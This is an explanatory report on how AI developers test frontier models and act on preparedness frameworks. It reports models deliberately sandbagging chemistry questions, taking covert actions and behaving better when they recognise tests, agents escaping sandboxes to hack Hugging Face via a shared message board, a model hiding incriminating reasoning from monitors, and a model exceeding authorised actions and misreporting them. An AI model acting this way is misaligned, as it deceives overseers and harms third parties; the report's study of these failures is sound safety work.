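Both sets of results could be accurate. A model may respect a clearly marked boundary in one setting and ignore a vaguer one in another, especially if it can't finish the task by permitted means. A score of zero on a single propensity test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in other settings, though even one serious violation shows that the model is capable of committing one.

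Testers can also mistake correct behaviour for a violation. Metavert describes cases from January 2026 in which evaluators penalised agents for aiming at a stated score threshold, even though the agents had followed their instructions.

Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model goes beyond its task once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 95 percent chance of completing 500 test runs without doing so. But if 30,000 agents using that model each attempt one task a day, about three a day will go beyond their task.

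Developers can look for such cases by monitoring real work. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by the agents on its platform before they carry it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Mint reports that a second system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those transcripts reach a person. Some of the blocked actions were probably harmless, and the figures leave out any violations the monitors missed.

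## How far can the test results be trusted?

Most of the faults in these tests make a model look weaker or better behaved than it is. Developers use the results mainly to argue that a model is safe enough to use, so they have the least reason to look for errors of this kind.

### Scores that come out too low

Weak elicitation is the most common fault, partly because testers have so little time. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, while an attacker can keep trying for months after a release. Outside testers sometimes start earlier, with a checkpoint (a snapshot of a model still in training), which gives them more time but probably a weaker model. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. It said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that testers of o3, a reasoning model from 2025, got early checkpoints and the final release candidates.

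A model can also do badly on purpose. In tests that Apollo Research and OpenAI described in September 2025, o3 came across a document saying a model would not be deployed if it did too well in chemistry. It then deliberately got some chemistry questions wrong, and its written reasoning showed that it had planned to. The researchers had built the situation to see whether this could happen, so the result is poor evidence of how often it does.

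Sandbagging is hard to detect from a score alone. On a test with four options per question, guessing yields about 25 percent, so a score of 5 percent would reveal sandbagging, because the model would have to identify the right answers to avoid them. But a model that scored 60 percent when it could have scored 90 would look the same as one that was less capable in chemistry.

Tests can also become so easy that they no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

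### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) presents some of the best evidence on this problem. OpenAI and Apollo measured how often models took "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They then trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests.

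The researchers found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were in a test. They also found that this belief can become much more common during training. In one experimental run, the share of tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

A rough calculation shows how much this could distort the results. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction *a* of them. Then

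*measured rate = real rate × (1 − a)*

If the model takes covert actions in 10 percent of real tasks but never in tests it recognises, testers would measure a rate of 9.8 percent when it recognises 2 percent of tests, and 7.9 percent when it recognises 20.6 percent. Recognition alone could explain the 30-fold drop only if it rose from zero to about 97 percent of tests. So the training probably reduced covert actions, unless the models recognised far more tests than they mentioned. Counting mentions can't rule that out, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

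On the other side, the four older models in AISI's sabotage tests could not reliably tell the scenarios from real use.

OpenAI acknowledged that much of this research depends on reading the model's written reasoning. In 2025, some of o3's reasoning was already hard to follow because it used ordinary words in odd ways. Training can make the reasoning even less reliable as evidence if it rewards a model for reasoning that looks innocent.

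There is also far too much of this reasoning for people to read, so developers have AI read it. Anthropic's automation index relies on ratings by the company's own models, and Anthropic had Claude review its August risk assessment. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack also had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

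Adding more AI graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If two graders each miss 10 percent of violations and their errors are independent, both would miss the same violation only 1 percent of the time. A second copy of the same model would probably miss mostly the same violations as the first.

### What ten runs can show

Even a perfectly designed test can mislead if testers run it only a few times. Suppose a model attempts an attack ten times and always fails. If its true success rate were 26 percent, the chance of this happening would be

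*(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 5%*

So at the usual 95 percent confidence, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26 percent.

A few successes are nearly as hard to interpret. AISI reported three completed attacks in ten runs for Claude Mythos Preview, and later the same result for GPT-5.5. With so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for each model's true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent, so either model could fail 14 times in 15 or succeed about two times in three.

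Running a test more times makes its result more reliable, but an attacker can also try more than once. The last column below assumes that the model's true success rate is the highest one consistent with the test results, and that each attempt is independent.

| Runs without a success | Highest true rate still plausible | Chance that 50 attempts produce at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
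| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |

For hacking, 300 runs are affordable. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest network cost $168, so 300 would cost about $50,000. Recruiting 300 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work is much harder, and by the time they finish, the developer will have a newer model.

These calculations account only for chance variation between runs. Three hundred runs against one network can measure precisely how well a model attacks that network but still be a poor guide to how well it would attack another. The intervals also assume that the testers drew out the model's full ability in every run.

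### What "cannot rule out" means

This is why developers often say that they "cannot rule out" a capability, which doesn't mean that a test has found it. OpenAI used the phrase about Astra's cyber abilities, Google used similar language about Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic put its biological safeguards in place on the same basis.

As a precaution, this makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *L* the harm to expect if it has and nobody adds safeguards, and *C* the cost of safeguards that would prevent the harm. A company should add them if

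*p × L > C*

If the safeguards cost $20 million and the harm they would prevent is estimated at $1 billion, the company should adopt them once the probability of that harm exceeds 2 percent. Few tests can lower the estimated probability to 2 percent, so waiting for proof of danger would usually be a mistake.

"Cannot rule out" is a poor substitute for measurement, because it could describe a 3 percent chance or a 60 percent chance, and an outsider cannot tell which. A company that uses the phrase for every new model also has less reason to pay for the slow studies that might settle the question. OpenAI did better with Astra, because it followed up with a firm rating within four weeks.

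The precaution is also easiest to take when *C* is small. If a threshold calls for a pause instead of another classifier, *C* is far larger, and a company will want much more evidence before it declares that a model has crossed it. According to GovAI, Anthropic's previous policy gave the company a reason not to declare such thresholds crossed, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Sceptics should therefore look hardest at cases where a company says it *can* rule a capability out. Anthropic did this for automated research in February, relying mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

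### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside checks were once mostly tests of a model around the time of its release. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their safety tests on each other's public models, as OpenAI reported that August. This helps find blind spots, because a company has not trained its model against a rival's private tests. But rivals were unlikely to show each other their training records or unreleased models.

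Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill that gap. In September 2026, Altman promised to give them "employee-like" access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
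| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Sets its own priorities within that run; the two are still negotiating a second assessment, of monitoring |
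| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; can't publish results about internal-only models |

The assessors will see things that outsiders rarely do, including unreleased models and training data. But OpenAI controls much of what they can learn from its staff. Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that this kind of work has no standards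 yet.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo has the valuable right to say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that an employee who wants to pass on a concern has to use channels the company can watch.

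Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Zvi notes that OpenAI's stated reason for firing them was that they shared information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, and that the firings could make their former colleagues more cautious with the assessors. The three have an obvious grievance, but the published terms support much of their argument.

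The safeguards against conflicts of interest look weak. OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which is a good sign of its independence, but most accountants would worry about an auditor that its client might one day buy.

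The biggest omission is probably that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Each project could produce useful research without answering that question.

### Anthropic's evaluators

When Amodei made Anthropic's commitment in September, he said embedded evaluators should verify that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

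Jurkovic and colleagues point out that Anthropic has since described a level of access beyond what METR had when it reviewed the misalignment section of the August Risk Report. The closest completed example of such access is the 11 weeks METR spent studying the pace of research at Anthropic. But that study was not part of the new programme, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduced.

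Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely in that study, disclose the redactions, and explain whether they mattered. These terms were better than those of METR's two earlier reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports in 2026, which the company could have vetoed, though it redacted nothing in either. They were also better than the terms of a pilot at OpenAI that summer, in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found flaws in the company's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

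Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

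METR accepts model access and tokens from companies but refuses payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. It has also published conclusions that its hosts must have disliked. This is decent evidence that METR will say what it thinks. Gyges is right about authority, though, because METR can publish criticism but can't make anyone act on it.

### When METR disagrees

METR's review of the February Risk Report shows that an outsider with some access can find weaknesses in a developer's evidence. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Even 16 answers of "unlikely" would be consistent with a real chance of either 1 percent or 45 percent.

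Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but did not do the same with people whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model had reached the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

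METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. The record of public use was good evidence in May, but it did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February.

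Anthropic wrote in the August report that AI was accelerating progress "by less than a factor of 2". According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from figures in the report's private version that the factor was 1.97. Anthropic's statement was therefore true, but readers could hardly have guessed from it how close the company was to its threshold of 2. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

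METR still agreed that the risk was low, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic's models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said that this model probably had not met the threshold. Outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the decision because Anthropic had METR redact forecasts for future models.

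METR has also tried to compare companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk from misaligned agents inside each company. METR says the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

### Grading the companies

Outside groups also grade the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, asks a panel of experts to grade them in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range. No company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers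 plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human performance.

The panel relies on public documents and on what companies choose to say in a survey, so it partly rewards openness. That seems fair, but a company could improve its grade by publishing more without making its models safer. The institute also campaigns against superintelligence, so its panel may apply stricter standards than a neutral group would.

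SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, looked only at the frameworks. Its *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

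Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept. The lack of such a limit is also the main gap in OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. A numerical limit would be hard to calculate from tests this uncertain.

Both sets of grades predate Anthropic's rewritten policy and Google DeepMind's version 3.1, so the rankings may have changed. SaferAI would probably mark Anthropic down for dropping its commitment to pause, and the institute's panel might give it credit for publishing Risk Reports.

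## What did developers do when models reached the thresholds?

Since May 2025, several models have reached a threshold or come so close that the developer could not rule it out. In the cases below, the company still released the model, with extra safeguards and sometimes to fewer people at first. The longest pauses in training, and the decision to shelve a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, happened for other reasons.

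### Safeguards before proof

The first case was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections. *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy at the time required the stricter protections unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had determined this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not yet do so for Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, stayed at ASL-2.

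The evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous was tentative. According to a critic's post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, TIME reported that evaluators thought the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started preparing the protections before it had a model that might need them. That head start is probably why Anthropic announced no delay.

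ASL-2 had protected the model weights only against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 aims to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups, using more than 100 security controls. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the system lets out at most 10 megabytes a second (both numbers are invented). Copying them would take

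*2,000,000 ÷ 10 = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days*

which gives security staff a chance to notice. Anthropic called its first version of this control preliminary.

The classifiers targeted extended help with making a weapon, and "universal jailbreaks", which are techniques that consistently unlock such help. They did not target single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a well-known poison. This narrow focus kept the extra computation moderate and made the classifiers less likely to block harmless conversations.

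Two months later, on 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI similarly treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It had set out its plans for biological safeguards in June, as its models approached the High threshold. For ChatGPT agent, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and ran classifiers on its traffic from the start.

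Neither company had to give up much, because both had built the safeguards in advance and few customers need help with dangerous pathogens. Restricting help with hacking is harder commercially, since the people who want a model to find software flaws include those whose job is to fix them.

### Restricting who can use a model

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. OpenAI says it relied on refusals, classifiers and later investigation of suspicious use, and strengthened these safeguards with each launch. It also gave approved security professionals more freedom than other customers, so that the safeguards would hinder defenders less.

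Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which could complete some of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network. It gave the model only to selected organisations at first and, by Amodei's account, held back the wider release for about four months, the longest delay among these cases. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the company made both decisions on its own judgement, outside its thresholds.

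Google DeepMind's closest case appears to be Gemini 4 Argon, which might have been approaching several thresholds. This finding is weaker than OpenAI's about GPT-6 Astra, which concerned whether the model had already reached a threshold.

### Twenty-seven days with Astra

After only a few days of striking results, OpenAI decided on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It told the public the next day. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

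OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that by 18 August some Astra work met the new requirements, but "a significant number of workloads" were still paused. Staff moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first.

It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the Critical threshold, because OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, including some of Astra's training, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It held back its largest run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Mythos is arguably an earlier example if slowing a release counts.

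OpenAI promises to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified good enough safeguards, but this rule, the strictest in its framework, may never have applied. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, in the same announcement that described the safeguards and judged them sufficient. For the previous 25 days, the model's rating was uncertain, so work that met the interim requirements could continue. This was a reasonable way to handle uncertain evidence, but it also means that a company can influence when a promised halt begins by choosing when to issue a firm rating.

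OpenAI had to protect against both misuse and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. On the company's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make five independent attempts at those rates, the chance that at least one would get past the refusals would be

*1 − 0.915^5 ≈ 36%*

for Astra, and about 93 percent for Sol. Classifiers should catch some of the attempts that the model doesn't refuse. Even so, 36 percent is high enough to explain why OpenAI also restricted access.

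Those restrictions mostly concerned hacking. Astra's rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, with a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A small group of testers got the most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI warned everyone else that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

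OpenAI monitored Astra's reasoning and actions after release to protect against misalignment. It had also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

Transformer gave a less reassuring account, saying that Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, and was very aware of being tested. If this is right, the monitoring of Astra and the model's perfect result in that test both deserve less trust.

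### The test that became an attack

The break-in at Hugging Face began in July 2026, during the kind of test that preparedness frameworks require. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model could hack. As is usual in such tests, it had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers.

The models were supposed to work without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), they got out through an unknown flaw in supporting software, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and attacked it. METR found that about 1,200 agents had shared an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Both organizations attributed this serious attack to a narrow goal. OpenAI thought the agents were after the solutions, while METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them.

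The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also breached OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity connected with the board, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

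Security flaws let the agents get out but don't explain why they tried. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to look for ways around their environment when the permitted tools were broken or missing. Some received rewards after using these methods, which may have reinforced the behaviour.

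OpenAI's framework was poorly suited to this situation. It requires safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity before release or large-scale internal use, and the research model was never meant for release. Capability tests also deliberately reduce the safeguards on a model that may be dangerous and push it hard to succeed. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the attack, but the test was designed to run without them.

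OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. It also stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually resumed this work. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed, though OpenAI said this "did not halt all research".

OpenAI also replayed the records of the attack through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reported. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the system after seeing the attack used to test it. Detection also helps only if someone acts on it, as the June alert shows.

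Outsiders have checked only part of this history. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning signs in May and June, so the public account of those comes largely from OpenAI.

Anthropic and Meta also said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic's disclosure makes it harder to accept its claim, reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that its safeguards prevent the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

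### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a configuration error gave another OpenAI research model limited internet access during training, and the model contacted a public chatbot. This time, monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert had top priority, staff following OpenAI's August procedure should have stopped the run within about 45 minutes of the escape.

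OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. During the halt, teams of agents tried to break out of the company's research environments. They found new flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October.

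These findings raise doubts about OpenAI's decision to resume its largest run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. The September escape came just over three weeks later. The requirements were probably too weak, or OpenAI had not yet applied them everywhere.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood's pilot review had also found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

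OpenAI says the halt hurt it competitively. Anthropic delayed some training in November but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology publication.

### Eleven months without a filter

From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological weapons classifiers that Anthropic had introduced with Opus 4 did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and improve its models. This is the company's most serious known failure. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

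An internal setting had turned off the blocking and the logging, so the usual reviews could not catch what the classifiers missed. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not reliably screen out anyone who could make a known weapon with the model's help. Anthropic admitted that such a person could probably have been hired.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. The remaining 62 amount to roughly one for every two million exchanges. This suggests serious misuse was rare, but the review relied on a model to recognise requests that a careful attacker would try to disguise.

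Anthropic had built a safeguard because it knew its models might be dangerous, but it had failed to confirm that the safeguard was running everywhere people used the models. More capability testing would not have found this gap. Because of the Risk Report, the company at least had to explain the failure publicly.

### Stopped by an alignment test

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a model that a developer held back because of how it behaved. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) explains in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes did more than users had authorised without asking, and did not always report its actions accurately. The Free Press Journal reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the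 model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not publicly identify.

Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the company had made GPT-6.1 Astra less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model may also keep going when it should stop and ask. The September escape involved a different model, so it was not direct evidence against Astra.

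OpenAI's framework has no threshold for misalignment, so no single test score required this decision. The framework may still have influenced it indirectly. OpenAI says a model with Critical cyber capabilities must meet a very high standard of alignment because it could do serious damage without a malicious user, and GPT-6.1 Astra presumably had capabilities similar to its predecessor's.

Holding it back was also easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and still had a strong product to sell. But OpenAI did disclose an embarrassing result the day before its annual developer conference. The company has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

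Tests had missed a similar problem that summer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. A limited group of staff used the model and saw new kinds of failure that its evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, then turned those failures into new tests. Limited internal use can therefore reveal problems that prepared tests miss, but it exposes the company to those problems first.

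### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to the report, OpenAI gave responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a share sale.

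An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin added OpenAI's response to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and acknowledged that the company should have had the chance to comment before publication. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at the time of that update.

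The two accounts mostly agree on how OpenAI divided the work but disagree about whether a distinct team still exists, and outsiders can't settle that from the public statements. Constantin worried that no single team now had the full picture. OpenAI could answer that Jain has it, and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is modest evidence that her side of the company can stop a release. But the Hugging Face attack involved both hacking ability and misalignment, so someone still has to combine different specialists' assessments.

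### Which triggers held work back?

| Trigger | Case | Decision | Work held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Release with ASL-3 protections | No delay announced |
| Capability threshold | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Release with biological safeguards | No delay announced |
| Capability threshold | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Release with cyber safeguards | No delay announced |
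| Capability, but no formal threshold | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Give selected organisations access first | About four months |
| Capability threshold | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Strengthen safeguards and limit cyber access | Some internal work paused; release began 27 days after the warning |
| Incident | Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Withdraw the research model and strengthen security | Two-week pause in some training; largest run held until 28 August |
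| Incident | Internet escape, September 2026 | Halt training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days |
| Incident | Missing classifiers, found in 2026 | Review past conversations and disclose the gap | No delay announced |
| Behaviour in internal use | OpenAI's long-running model, July 2026 | Pause access and build new tests | Internal access, for an unstated period |
| Alignment test | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Shelve the model | Planned October release |

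Capability thresholds mostly changed how companies released their models. Incidents caused the broadest stops in training, and alignment tests led to the only cancelled release in the table.

A company that prepares well should have safeguards ready when a model needs them, so the lack of delays in the first three rows doesn't show that the thresholds failed. With Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the developers had anticipated the threshold. OpenAI had much less warning that Astra might reach the Critical level, and it had to pause work while it caught up.

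The triggers are also harder to compare than the table makes them look. Almost all the pauses happened at one company within about ten weeks, and Astra received its rating while OpenAI was still responding to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might have slowed Astra less if the attack hadn't happened, and it might have restarted its largest run sooner without the Critical rating.

Incidents have one advantage over test scores as a reason to stop, which is that outsiders can detect them and make them public. A company controls both the test and the rating, and it can debate for months whether a score crosses a threshold. Hugging Face had detected the break-in and made it public before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

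## How have the frameworks become legal duties?

Preparedness frameworks began as promises that a company could drop whenever it liked. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer for not having a framework, or for not following the one it has. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union imposes comparable duties through its AI Act. The American laws make the promises enforceable but let companies decide most of what they promise, including the level of danger at which they have to act.

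### From Seoul to statute

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024 agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks and to state the level at which a risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. More organisations joined later, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

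Nobody could enforce these commitments. Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but told Tech Monitor that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit, four developers had agreed to give access to their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Security Institute that access.

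**The European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework, sends regulators a report on each covered model and reports serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025).

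California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Later training counts towards the total, so the law would apply to a company that used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

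Every such developer must publish basic information about a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large" developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and internal use. With each new model, a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and their results. It can do this in a system card, which the big companies were already publishing.

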